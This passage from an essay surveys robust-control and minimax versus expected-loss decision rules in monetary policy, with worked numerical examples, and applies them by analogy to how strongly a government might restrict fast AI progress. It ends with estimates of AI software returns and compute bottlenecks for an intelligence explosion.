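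In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, Onatski and Stock (2002) tested how general the result was, using a two-equation model of the US economy that other economists had estimated from quarterly postwar data. In one equation, inflation depends on its own past and on the output gap, which is how far production is above or below normal capacity. In the other, the output gap depends on its own past and on the interest rate minus inflation. The central bank tries to keep inflation on target, the output gap small, and interest-rate changes gradual. It follows a simple rule that sets the interest rate to one number times inflation plus another times the output gap.

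Onatski and Stock then varied what the central bank feared.

| What the central bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it trusts the model) | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Worst mix of shocks and model errors, judged by squared misses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Worst mix of shocks and model errors, judged by the largest miss | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Model errors that change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
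| Changing errors only in the links between interest rate, output and inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

The rule that John Taylor proposed in 1993 uses 1.5 and 0.5. In the second row, θ is at its lower limit. A central bank following that row's rule would raise its interest rate by more than six points when inflation rose by one point, which is hard to imagine in practice.

When Onatski and Stock instead assumed errors that were constant over time, the response to output stayed about the same as without doubt, but the response to inflation weakened as the feared errors grew. It fell towards 1, the level below which the model economy becomes unstable. In a still simpler model, they assumed that the bank doubted only how strongly output affects inflation. Every rule that was best for a bank that trusted its model was then as robust as any rule could be, so doubt was no reason to respond more strongly.

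Onatski and Stock explain the cases where the bank responds more strongly with a bad scenario, in which the economy is unstable if left alone and monetary policy barely affects it. Only a very strong rule works in that scenario, so the bank adopts one, even though it causes large swings if the trusted model is roughly right.

The largest numbers are the least persuasive because they come from an exercise in which the bank guards against shocks and model errors together. Onatski and Stock point out that shocks alone can then produce the worst case, so we learn little from the exercise about a wrong model. They prefer to consider model errors that change over time, for which amplification is modest. But those modest figures come from the rule that keeps the economy stable under the largest possible errors, and Onatski and Stock could not calculate the rule with the smallest worst-case loss.

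Onatski and Stock also tested the effect of poor data, which matters for any government trying to measure AI progress. Athanasios Orphanides, an economist at the Federal Reserve, had argued that policymakers should respond less to data that might be mismeasured. When Onatski and Stock added realistic errors to the inflation and output figures, the strictest robust rule barely changed, with an inflation response between 5.8 and 6.2 instead of 6.4.

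Interest-rate rules that economists calculate as optimal usually respond much more strongly than the Federal Reserve does. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2000) asked whether fear of a wrong model could explain the Fed's restraint. They used a model of the US economy in which prices and long-term interest rates depend on what people expect, and estimated it mainly on data from 1972 to 1996.

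Tetlow and von zur Muehlen conclude that "the denser the fog of Knightian uncertainty, the greater the tendency for decisive action." The strength of the response depended on how specific the fear was. For a central bank that cared more about output than inflation, the benchmark rule eventually raised the interest rate by 6.6 points for each lasting point of inflation, compared with an estimated 2.6 for the Fed. When the bank had a general fear that its model was wrong somewhere, this response rose to 8.0 or 8.8 points, depending on how the bank measured its losses, while its response to output rose in one case and fell in the other. When the bank instead feared errors in particular parts of the model, such as the effect of interest rates on demand, the inflation response fell to between 1.1 and 3.2. One of these rules, designed against a lasting shift in how output depends on its own past,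 gave responses of 2.0 to inflation and 0.8 to output, close to the Fed's 2.6 and 0.8.

This conclusion needs qualifying because some of the difference in strength may come from the rules' different objectives. Their weaker rules, like some of Onatski and Stock's, maximise the errors the economy can withstand without becoming unstable, while their stronger rules minimise a worst-case loss. The weaker rules also did worse than the benchmark if the trusted model was right, with losses between 4.8 and 17.3 compared with 3.8. The paper is inconsistent about rules that guard against one-time parameter shifts, which its abstract lists among the stronger rules but its results show to be weaker.

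Fear of specific errors can strengthen the response. In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, Giannoni also studied a model in which people look ahead and the central bank is unsure of the model's parameters. He found that robust rules generally call for a stronger response. Whether the response should be stronger or weaker therefore depends on which errors the policymaker fears and how they enter the model, and knowing only that the parameters are uncertain is not enough to determine it.

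### Is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Even when robust control gives a clear answer, a government needs a reason to accept it. Defenders of the method often cite the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who in 1989 based minimax on axioms about a person's choices, as Savage had done for the expected-loss rule. They proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms behaves as if she had a set of probability distributions in mind and judged each action by its worst expected result across the set.

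One of the axioms expresses a taste for hedging. Ellsberg's urn holds red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio. Someone who does not care which colour she bets on may still like to choose it by tossing a coin, because the toss gives her an even chance of winning whatever the ratio is. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory also explains Ellsberg's result. If she thinks the share of red balls could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, she treats a bet on either colour as a 40% chance of winning, and so prefers an urn known to be half red and half black.

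Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, connect this theory to robust control by using the alternatives around the trusted model as its set of distributions. They also show that a government can restrain its imagined opponent either by penalizing distortions or by capping their size. The two versions generally rank policies differently, but for any cap there is a θ that leads to the same decision. In the one-period example, a government that feared any distortion of up to 3.3 in either direction, with no penalty, would choose a restriction of 6.7, the same as at θ = 2.

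The axioms prove less than defenders sometimes suggest. Barlevy observes that they show minimax behaviour is coherent, but not that people ought to behave that way or that many do. Ellsberg's result does not establish either claim, since it has other explanations and does not confirm every axiom. The theory also describes one person's choices in one problem, so someone who follows the minimax rule when lost a mile from the road need not follow it when lost two miles away. Bellman, however, meant the rule as general advice. As Hansen and colleagues acknowledge, the axioms do not determine which distributions belong in the set, so a government could satisfy all of them and still not know how large a distortion to fear.

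Barlevy quotes an objection from Lars Svensson, an economist and former central banker, that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome of robust control." In the one-period example, the opponent does always go as far as the penalty on him allows, and the government sets its restriction for that case. Barlevy replies that the method is for people who cannot assign probabilities, and without probabilities nobody can call the worst case unlikely. He adds that a policy that is best in the worst case is usually close to best in similar cases. The example supports this, since a restriction of 6.7 beats 5 at every true gap above 11.7, not only at 13.3.

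Svensson's objection still has some force because few governments are completely ignorant. Advisers may agree that a gap of 11 is much more plausible than one of 17 even if they cannot give exact probabilities, but the minimax rule lets them use that judgement only by changing θ.

The economist Christopher Sims objects that minimax violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you would prefer one action whichever way an uncertain event turned out, you should also prefer it before you know. In Ellsberg's second example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix, and a winning bet pays $100. Someone following minimax prefers betting on red to betting on black, because the urn may contain no black balls. But if yellow also wins on both bets, she switches to "black or yellow", which has 60 certain winners, over "red or yellow", which might have only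 30.

The second pair of bets is the same as the first, except that yellow now wins whichever bet she chooses. If she draws yellow, her choice makes no difference. If she doesn't, she faces the original choice between red and black, so by the principle she should have chosen red again. People who violate the principle can in theory be led into a series of bets that they are almost sure to lose. Sims therefore advises policymakers to form their own probabilities, however rough, and use the expected-loss rule.

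Barlevy collects several replies. Marciano Siniscalchi, a decision theorist, sees no basic rule of rationality that requires everyone to find such choices troubling. Menahem Yaari showed that people who use the expected-loss rule are also vulnerable to certain losing bets of this kind. Charles Manski, an econometrician, considers the appeal of minimax a personal matter, since some decision-makers think it essential to guard against the worst and others do not. Barlevy agrees that it is a matter of taste. That answer suits a hiker better than a minister, because a minister's taste for safety also affects other people, who could miss out on medicines or lose control of AI.

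Sims accepts one use of robust control. A policymaker can work out which beliefs would justify the robust action and then consider whether she holds them, or might on reflection. In the one-period example, advisers who recommend a restriction of 6.7 could ask the minister whether she thinks the gap is closer to 13 than to 10. If she does, she can justify the restriction without the opponent, but if she finds 13 absurd, she has a reason to raise θ. This check does not work for every minimax policy. Barlevy notes that in the forest example, no set of probabilities for the road's position would make the hiker's minimax path the shortest on average.

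## What is uncertain decides the direction

Barlevy argues that Brainard and the early robust-control studies disagree because their policymakers were unsure of different things. If so, the choice of decision rule should matter less than it seems to. He checks this by applying both rules to the same uncertainty, and they tend to move the policy response in the same direction.

In his account, the direction depends on whether an unknown makes errors on one side more harmful than errors on the other. A government unsure what a restriction does can avoid that uncertainty by holding back, but one unsure how long a gap will last risks more harm by doing too little, because a lasting gap does more damage than a brief one.

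### A gap measured with error

A government sees only an imperfect measurement of the gap, such as an outside estimate of how much AI has sped up a laboratory's research. A measurement of 10 could come from a gap of 10 or from a smaller gap and a large error.

The expected-loss rule combines the reading with what the government believed beforehand. Suppose the government had expected a gap of 0 on average, and that its uncertainty about the gap and the error in the reading both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Its best estimate of the gap is then

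reading × (variance of the earlier belief) / (variance of the earlier belief + variance of the error)

If the error and the belief have equal variance, a reading of 10 counts as 5. If the error has three times the variance of the belief, the same reading counts as 2.5.

The government should respond to its estimate in full. With k = 1 and an estimate of 5, the best restriction is 5. If both variances are 50, the average loss at that strength is 25. The average loss is 50 if the government ignores the reading and sets a restriction of 0, and also 50 if it takes the reading at face value and sets 10.

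The restriction of 5 equals the certainty benchmark, because 5 is the average value of the gap once the reading is in. It is therefore not attenuated, even though it is smaller than the reading of 10. The same arithmetic can also justify a larger restriction than the reading alone would. A government that had expected a gap of 10 and then received a reading of 0 would also estimate the gap at 5, and would restrict AI even though the latest measurement showed no problem.

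Minimax gives similar answers if the government has similar information. Suppose the government knows that the gap lies between −10 and 10, and that the reading cannot be wrong by more than 10. A reading of 10 then leaves every gap from 0 to 10 possible, and a restriction of 5 minimizes the worst loss. If the government knew nothing about the gap beforehand, the range would run from 0 to 20 and minimax would choose 10, the raw reading. The expected-loss rule would choose almost the same restriction, since a prior belief with an enormous variance gives the reading almost all the weight. Under both rules, the government discounts the reading because of what it already knew.

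It can help to look for a quantity with smaller errors. *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty* (Giannoni, 2006) cites work by Orphanides on the US output gap, where later revisions changed the estimated level by as much as 5.6 percentage points but the estimated quarterly change by much less. Giannoni's interest-rate rule responds to the change, not the level. A government might likewise find it easier to tell that a laboratory has sped up since last quarter than to estimate how far its pace exceeds what safeguards can match.

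### An unknown effect

Brainard's formula uses the variance of the effect k, which the policymaker may not know. Barlevy therefore supposes that the policymaker knows only the smallest and largest effect that one unit of policy could have. If every possible effect is positive, the minimax response is

u = x / (midpoint of the range)

At this strength, the smallest and largest effects cause equal losses. Otherwise, the policymaker could reduce the worst loss by adjusting u slightly.

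Suppose x = 10 and the advisers' best single estimate of k is 1, so the benchmark is 10. The last column of the table shows the expected-loss rule's choice when the two ends of the range are equally likely.

| Effect lies between | Minimax restriction | Worst loss under minimax | Expected-loss restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 10 | 25 | 8 |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | 6.7 | 44 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 and 1.1 | 12.5 | 14 | 11 |
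| −0.1 and 2.1 | 0 | 100 | 4.5 |

In the first row, the range is symmetric around 1, so the benchmark restriction misses the target by 5 at either end and is the minimax choice.

In the second row, the policy might be far stronger than expected. A restriction of 10 would fall short by 5 if the policy is at its weakest and overshoot by 15 if it is at its strongest. The minimax restriction is therefore lower, at 6.7, which misses by 6.7 in both cases. In the third row, the policy might be much weaker than expected but only slightly stronger, so the minimax restriction rises to 12.5.

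The expected-loss rule moves in the same direction from row to row, and it gives a weaker restriction than minimax in the first three. Its value of 11 in the third row is still attenuated, because if effects of 0.5 and 1.1 are equally likely, the average effect is 0.8 and the benchmark becomes 12.5.

Barlevy describes the minimax policy in Brainard's setting as a more extreme form of Brainard's attenuation, which is accurate for the fourth row but overstated for the others. When all the possible effects are positive and the range is symmetric, minimax does not attenuate at all, whereas Brainard's policymaker always does if the policy's effect is unrelated to the noise. Barlevy also argues that a policymaker should usually expect past data to give a symmetric range, because if the noise in the data is symmetric, large effects are no easier to rule out than small ones. A government that uses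 a lopsided range therefore needs another reason for it, such as knowledge of how laboratories evade rules.

In the fourth row, the minimax restriction drops to zero as soon as the effect might be negative. A restriction would have a negative effect if it widened the gap, for example by driving research to less careful developers. Barlevy explains the result by imagining a malicious opponent who sets the effect within its range. If the range includes zero, the opponent can make the policy ineffective, so no restriction can guarantee a smaller loss than doing nothing. If the range includes negative values, the opponent can make any restriction worse than doing nothing.

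The change is abrupt. If the effect ranges from 0.01 to 1.99, the minimax restriction is 10, with a worst-case loss of 98. If the effect ranges from −0.01 to 2.01, the same restriction has a worst-case loss of 102, while doing nothing has a loss of 100, so the minimax choice is to do nothing. To avoid 2 points of worst-case loss, the government gives up a restriction that would have closed the whole gap if the effect were 1. If the range is exactly 0 to 2, every restriction from 0 to 10 has the same worst-case loss, so minimax does not determine which one to choose.

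When the range of possible effects is lopsided, a small increase in the advisers' pessimism can move the best restriction from its strongest level to zero. If the effect lies between 0.5 and 1.1, the best restriction is 12.5. If fear of evasion lowers the bottom of the range to 0.01, it rises to 18, but if the bottom falls to −0.01, the best restriction drops to zero.

Barlevy concedes that minimax looks unattractive here, since it makes a large change in policy for a small gain in one scenario. He notes that a policymaker can allow any effect and penalise unlikely ones instead of setting a sharp limit on the range. In robust control, θ sets this penalty. The expected-loss rule reduces the restriction smoothly as the range widens, and still chooses 4.5 in the fourth row.

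Doing nothing can be the minimax answer for other reasons too. Barlevy cites an example by the economists Narayana Kocherlakota and Christopher Phelan in which intervention cannot improve on the best available outcome but makes a worse one possible. A policymaker who considers only worst cases would therefore not intervene.

### Unknown persistence

To study persistence, Barlevy simplifies a problem that Sargent posed in 1999. In the AI version, a government sets this quarter's restriction after seeing last quarter's gap but before seeing this quarter's. This quarter's gap is ρ times last quarter's plus noise, and k = 1. The restriction offsets this quarter's gap but does not change how the underlying gap develops.

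The government follows the rule

u = a × last quarter's gap

If it knew ρ, it would set a = ρ. With ρ = 0.7 and a gap of 10, it would expect a gap of 7 and restrict by 7.

Now suppose ρ is either 0.5 or 0.9. The average is 0.7, so the benchmark is a = 0.70, and it misses by 20% of last quarter's gap whichever value is true. The miss does more harm when ρ = 0.9, because gaps are larger on average when they last longer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the gap has a standard deviation of 11.5 when ρ = 0.5 and 22.9 when ρ = 0.9, so the average squared miss is about four times as large when ρ = 0.9.

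The average loss each quarter is the variance of the noise, which the government cannot avoid, plus

(ρ − a)² × (variance of the noise) / (1 − ρ²)

The table shows this extra loss for three rules. It uses the unrounded values of a.

| Rule | a | Extra loss if ρ = 0.5 | Extra loss if ρ = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty benchmark | 0.70 | 5.3 | 21.1 | 13.2 |
| Minimax | 0.77 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
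| Expected loss, even odds | 0.82 | 13.6 | 3.4 | 8.5 |

Both rules produce a stronger response than the benchmark, but the minimax response is weaker than the expected-loss one. After a gap of 10, minimax restricts by 7.7 and the expected-loss rule by 8.2.

Minimax raises a until the two possible losses are equal. The expected-loss rule raises it further, because at that point a small increase still removes more loss in the persistent case than it adds in the other. Both rules set a to a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.9. The expected-loss rule weights each value by the variance of the gap it produces, which gives 0.9 a weight of 80%. Minimax weights by the standard deviation, which gives 0.9 a weight of 67%.

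Amplification therefore does not depend on pessimism. A government that assigned only a 10% probability to ρ = 0.9 would have a benchmark of 0.54, and the expected-loss rule would still give 0.62.

The result depends on other assumptions. Barlevy follows Sargent and has the policymaker set a once, with no chance to learn about ρ and adjust. The range must also be centred on a positive number. If ρ were equally likely to be −0.2 or 0.2, the two errors would do the same damage and the benchmark would not change. The formula works only when ρ is below 1. As the higher possible value approaches 1, both rules move close to it. With possible values of 0.5 and 0.99, the benchmark is 0.75, minimax chooses 0.92 and the expected-loss rule chooses 0.98. At ρ = 1 or above, the variance of the gap grows without limit and the average loss is not finite.

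Economists using the expected-loss rule found amplification before robust control reached monetary policy. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010) traces the result to Roger Craine, who in 1979 studied a policymaker whose only target was output. Output depended on its own past and on money supply growth. Craine found that when the policymaker was unsure how strongly output depended on its past, policy should be tighter on average than under certainty.

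Söderström (2000), in *Monetary policy with uncertain parameters*, found a similar result for inflation. When inflation's persistence is uncertain, a stronger policy response can be optimal because it reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the other parameters in his model makes the optimal response weaker.

The mechanism is close to the reverse of Brainard's, in which a larger restriction makes the outcome less certain. Unknown persistence multiplies whatever gap the policymaker leaves open, so closing more of the gap now makes the future more certain.

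Uncertain persistence gives a reason to do more only if the benchmark policy leaves some of the gap open. Pinkwart explains that Söderström's result holds only if the central bank cares about output as well as inflation. Such a bank tolerates some inflation to protect output, and uncertain persistence makes that inflation riskier. A bank that cares only about inflation already plans to remove all of it, and in Söderström's model it behaves as it would under certainty.

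That seems to contradict Craine, whose policymaker also had only one target. Pinkwart traces the disagreement to how inflation is measured. Söderström measures it as the distance from the target, so uncertain persistence has no effect when inflation is on target. If persistence instead acts on the whole inflation rate, it matters even then. With a 2% target, persistence that turns out 0.1 higher than expected pushes inflation 0.2 points above target without any other shock. With a 4% target, it pushes inflation up by 0.4 points. In this version, the bank should keep its interest rate somewhat higher even when inflation is on target and output is normal. Pinkwart does not consider either version the right one, since the answer depends on how surprises in persistence are related to other shocks.

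The case for a government to restrict AI depends on what the uncertain feedback acts on. If it acts only on the part of progress that exceeds what safeguards can match, a government has no reason to act while safeguards are keeping up. If it acts on the whole pace of progress, there is an argument for some restriction even then.

### An unknown trade-off between two goals

A government may also care about the burden restrictions place on the public, as in the earlier example with an imagined opponent. Its loss is then y² + u². With x = 10 and k = 1, the benchmark restriction is 5, which leaves a gap of 5. Now suppose k could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so the government does not know how much more restriction it needs to narrow the gap by a given amount.

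Barlevy bases an example of this kind on Giannoni's work. In the monetary version, y is inflation and u is the output that the central bank gives up to reduce it. The policymaker commits to a level of inflation and gives up whatever output that requires. A government that promised to reduce the gap to 5 would need a restriction of 10 if k turned out to be 0.5, and its loss would be 25 + 100 = 125.

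| Gap the government promises | Loss if k = 0.5 | Loss if k = 1 | Loss if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (certainty benchmark) | 125 | 50 | 36 |
| 6.9 (expected loss, ends equally likely) | 86 | 57 | 52 |
| 8 (minimax) | 80 | 68 | 66 |

Under minimax, the government promises a gap of 8, the same gap it would choose if it were certain that k was 0.5. In the earlier examples, minimax balances two opposite dangers. Here the only danger is that closing the gap will be expensive, so the government plans as if it will be. The expected-loss rule shifts the promised gap in the same direction, but by less.

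Minimax therefore protects the goal that could suffer more than expected. Barlevy calls the monetary policy more aggressive because it keeps output steadier, but the same policy does less about inflation. For a government that measures its response by the size of the restriction, such a policy is attenuated. If the government chose the restriction directly instead of promising an outcome, the minimax rule would give 4 and the expected-loss rule 4.4, both below the benchmark of 5. This example is weaker support than the persistence example for the idea that robust policies are aggressive.

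The full version of Giannoni's model gives a different result. The central bank cares about inflation, the output gap and swings in its interest rate, and people's decisions depend on their expectations. The bank knows only plausible ranges for the model's parameters. The table compares the interest-rate rule the bank would follow if it knew the parameters exactly with the rule that does best in the worst case, and with an estimate of what the Federal Reserve did between 1987 and 1997.

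| Response of the interest rate to | Certainty | Robust rule | Estimated Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.64 | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| The current output gap | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Last quarter's interest rate | 2.16 | 2.35 | 1.16 |

In the worst case, demand disturbances move output more, and any output gap moves inflation more. The robust rule mostly guards against unstable inflation and allows larger swings in output, whereas the policymaker in the simplified example protects output. Both follow a similar principle, but which goal is in more danger depends on how the economy works.

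Robustness brings a small benefit here. In the worst case, the robust rule has a loss of 6.77, compared with 6.86 for the certainty rule. If the ordinary parameter estimates are right, the robust rule does slightly worse, with a loss of 0.93 instead of 0.91. Both comparisons assume the worst mix of supply shocks. The estimated Federal Reserve rule has a loss of 43.6 in the same worst case, so choosing between the two calculated rules matters much less than choosing a reasonable rule. Giannoni finds that the robust rule brings larger benefits when the parameters are much more uncertain.

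A bank can also switch from amplifying to attenuating when it learns more about the shocks, even if its model and decision rule stay the same. Giannoni distinguishes efficient supply shocks, which change the level of output that is best for the economy, from inefficient ones, such as firms raising their profit margins. If the bank knows that most supply shocks are efficient, a different set of parameters becomes the worst case, and the robust rule responds less strongly than the certainty rule.

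*Robustly Optimal Monetary Policy in a Behavioral Environment* (Bounader and Traficante, 2022) applies minimax to two unknowns in a single model: myopia, or how much people neglect the future when they make decisions, and price stickiness, or how rarely firms change their prices. Uncertainty about myopia alone weakens the central bank's response, while uncertainty about price stickiness, or about both together, strengthens it. All three cases use minimax, so the decision rule cannot explain the difference.

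Bounader and Traficante's result for myopia is also a problem for Barlevy's classification. In the conference version, they place myopia among the parameters that produce persistence, which by Barlevy's account should strengthen the response. The worst case is that people are least short-sighted, because expected inflation then feeds more strongly into prices today. The equations suggest that the response can still be weaker because people who look further ahead also react more to the weak demand they expect later, so the bank needs to raise its interest rate less today. An unknown that makes a problem more persistent can also make the remedy more effective, and classifying it under persistence is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

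Barlevy recommends working out the policy for each application. He claims no general rule, and notes that the economist Gregory Chow found few general results in a 1973 study of a broader version of Brainard's problem.

### When central bankers make exceptions

Central bankers who accept attenuation as a rule of thumb have named exceptions to it, most of which concern gaps that could last or grow. In his 2018 Jackson Hole speech, *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Powell recommended attenuation but described two situations in which doing too little could be worse than doing too much. One was an attempt to prevent a severe event, such as a financial crisis or a long period with interest rates at their lower limit. The other was a threat that inflation expectations would drift away from the target.

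Neither exception is about how well interest rates work. The exception for expectations fits both the persistence example, because inflation lasts longer when firms expect it, and the cautiousness bias that Dupraz and colleagues describe. The exception for severe events fits less well. A financial crisis may feed on itself, as a gap with a high ρ does, but the reason to act strongly may be that a crisis does far more harm than an equally large error in the other direction.

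Isabel Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, spoke at the same conference in August 2022, two months before euro area inflation passed 10%. In *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*, she argued for a path of determination over a path of caution. Her reasons were uncertainty about how persistent inflation would be, the risk to central banks' credibility, and the harm from acting too late. She linked the determined path to robust control.

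Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) quantify the argument about persistence in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. In early 2023, the Fund's staff projected that the European Central Bank's policy rate would peak at 3.7%. A robust policy would have taken the peak up to 0.6 percentage points higher, and the bank later closed about half of that gap. They argue that a central bank should assume inflation is persistent until it has convincing evidence otherwise. If it assumes low persistence and is wrong, it must raise rates much more sharply later, which could also destabilise financial markets.

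This is an argument against waiting to learn. In Sack's model, small steps let a central bank discover how strong its policy is. But Brandao-Marques and colleagues find that starting with an assumption of low persistence and correcting it while learning can be very harmful, because inflation continues in the meantime. They call a judgement about persistence "cautious" when it leads to higher interest rates, which matches the common use of the word in AI debates.

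Brandao-Marques and colleagues acknowledge that central banks are also unsure how strongly interest rates work, but they consider persistence arguably more important than the other unknowns. Much of their advice depends on that judgement, because someone who thought the effect of interest rates was the larger unknown could accept their reasoning about persistence and still recommend a smaller increase.

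The European Central Bank has since written a version of the exception into its official strategy. Its June 2025 strategy statement calls for forceful or persistent action when inflation stays far from the target in either direction for a sustained period, so that the deviation does not become entrenched in people's expectations. This condition depends on the size and duration of the gap, which suits a policymaker worried about persistence, but it does not cover what the bank should do when it doubts its own instruments.

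The final table collects the numerical examples. Its trade-off figures are the gaps the government promises, so a higher one means weaker action.

| Unknown | Example | Certainty benchmark | Expected-loss rule | Minimax rule | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present gap | Reading of 10, belief and error equally uncertain | 5 | 5 | 5 | None, once the reading is discounted |
| Effect, surely positive | 0.5 to 1.5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | Weaker under expected loss; under minimax it depends on the shape of the range |
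| Effect, possibly negative | −0.1 to 2.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 | Weaker under both |
| Persistence | ρ is 0.5 or 0.9, last gap was 10 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 7.7 | Stronger under both |
| Trade-off between goals | k from 0.5 to 1.5, costly restriction | 5 | 6.9 | 8 | Weaker on the gap, with more protection for the other goal |

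## How strongly AI feeds back into its own development

In the persistence example, a government had reason to respond more strongly than the benchmark, but the formula holds only when ρ is below one. Economists who study AI self-acceleration disagree about whether ρ is below one, though they frame the question as whether AI progress would speed up or slow down if AI did the research and nothing else changed.

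### How returns to research determine ρ

Many of them start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes software efficiency, which doubles when developers can get the same result with half the computing power:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × (research effort)^d / (efficiency)^β

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Developers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data, so the same effort now produces a smaller percentage gain. The exponent d is at most one, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

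Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^d. But ideas are now harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The returns to software research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, equal d/β. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by

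ρ = 2^(β × (returns − 1))

If β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, returns of 1.2 give ρ = 1.15, and the next three doublings take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. Returns of 0.8 give ρ = 0.87, and the next three doublings take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months.

Historical data can reveal the returns, but they do not separate d from β. They can therefore show whether ρ is above or below one, but not how far from one it is. With returns of 1.2, for example, ρ is 1.07 if β is 0.5 and 1.32 if β is 2.

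Using this number as the ρ of earlier sections involves two approximations. The formula gives the factor for the whole pace of progress, but the gap is only the part that safeguards cannot match. If the pace is 30 and safeguards can match 20, the gap is 10. When the pace grows by a factor of 1.15, to 34.5, the gap rises to 14.5, an increase of 45%. The pace and the gap grow by the same factor only if safeguards speed up in the same proportion. Because the feedback acts on the whole pace, a gap can also open where there was none, as it did in Pinkwart's example of a 2% inflation target.

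The formula also gives the change in pace per doubling, but governments work in calendar years. If ρ is 1.15 per doubling and the first doubling takes a year, the doublings get shorter, so the pace grows by a factor of 1.15 in the first year, 1.27 in the fourth and 2.4 in the seventh. In this model, efficiency becomes infinite before the end of the eighth year. If ρ is 0.87, the doublings get longer, so the pace falls by 13% in the first year but only 7% in the seventh.

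Efficiency cannot become infinite, so Davidson and Houlden (2025) add a ceiling in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They subtract a constant from the returns at every doubling, so the returns reach zero at the ceiling and a ρ above one is always temporary. They place the ceiling between a million-fold and a 10^16-fold improvement beyond the point of full automation. If the returns start at 1.2, they fall to one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. By then efficiency has improved only tenfold if the ceiling is at the low end of that range, and about 460-fold if it is at the high end.

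### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input over the same period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in laboratory staff at about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07.

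Tadepalli also compares this figure with earlier ones. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision. The last column applies the formula with β = 1.

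| Source | Evidence | Returns: central estimate (range) | ρ per doubling at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given (1–4) | 1.00–8.0 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Mainly computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 1.15 (0.66–6.1) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 0.89 (0.72–1.09) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 1.85 (1.05–4.6) |
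| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 1.20 (0.83–2.1) |
| Tadepalli | Language models, with a check from vision | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 1.05 (0.68–2.9) |

Four of the six ranges include values both above and below one. The highest values of ρ should not be taken literally, since few researchers expect the pace to rise eightfold with every doubling, and β may be well below one.

Most of the disagreement comes from the numerator, efficiency growth. Tadepalli pools four estimates of it that differ by more than a factor of ten. His preferred estimate is a 3.2-fold gain a year, based on the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of better hardware. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted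 for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training.

That finding matters more for ρ than its weight in an average suggests, because the formula assumes a fixed stock of chips, and gains that appear only as training runs grow might not continue if the stock stays fixed. If the remaining gain of about 9% a year were the right figure, the returns would be about 0.1 and ρ about 0.54.

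Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress can accelerate by itself, while learning everything else in his model would remove 24%. He admits that the data are weak and cover different periods, since his staff figures mostly begin in late 2022 and his preferred efficiency figures begin in April 2024.

### Whether chips would hold research back

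Testing new ideas requires chips. If AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better small experiments, a fixed supply slows them only a little. Otherwise, they will end up waiting for results, however many of them there are. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. When it is above one, more of either can make up for a shortage of the other, and when it is zero, the two must grow together.

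Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research requires experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Because the models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. Under this assumption the estimate was −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in economic theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

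The two results imply very different values of ρ. With an elasticity of 2.58, the formula above still applies. With an elasticity near zero, research effort stops growing once chips run short, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Then ρ = 2^(−β), which is 0.5 when β = 1, however high the returns are. Progress could then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

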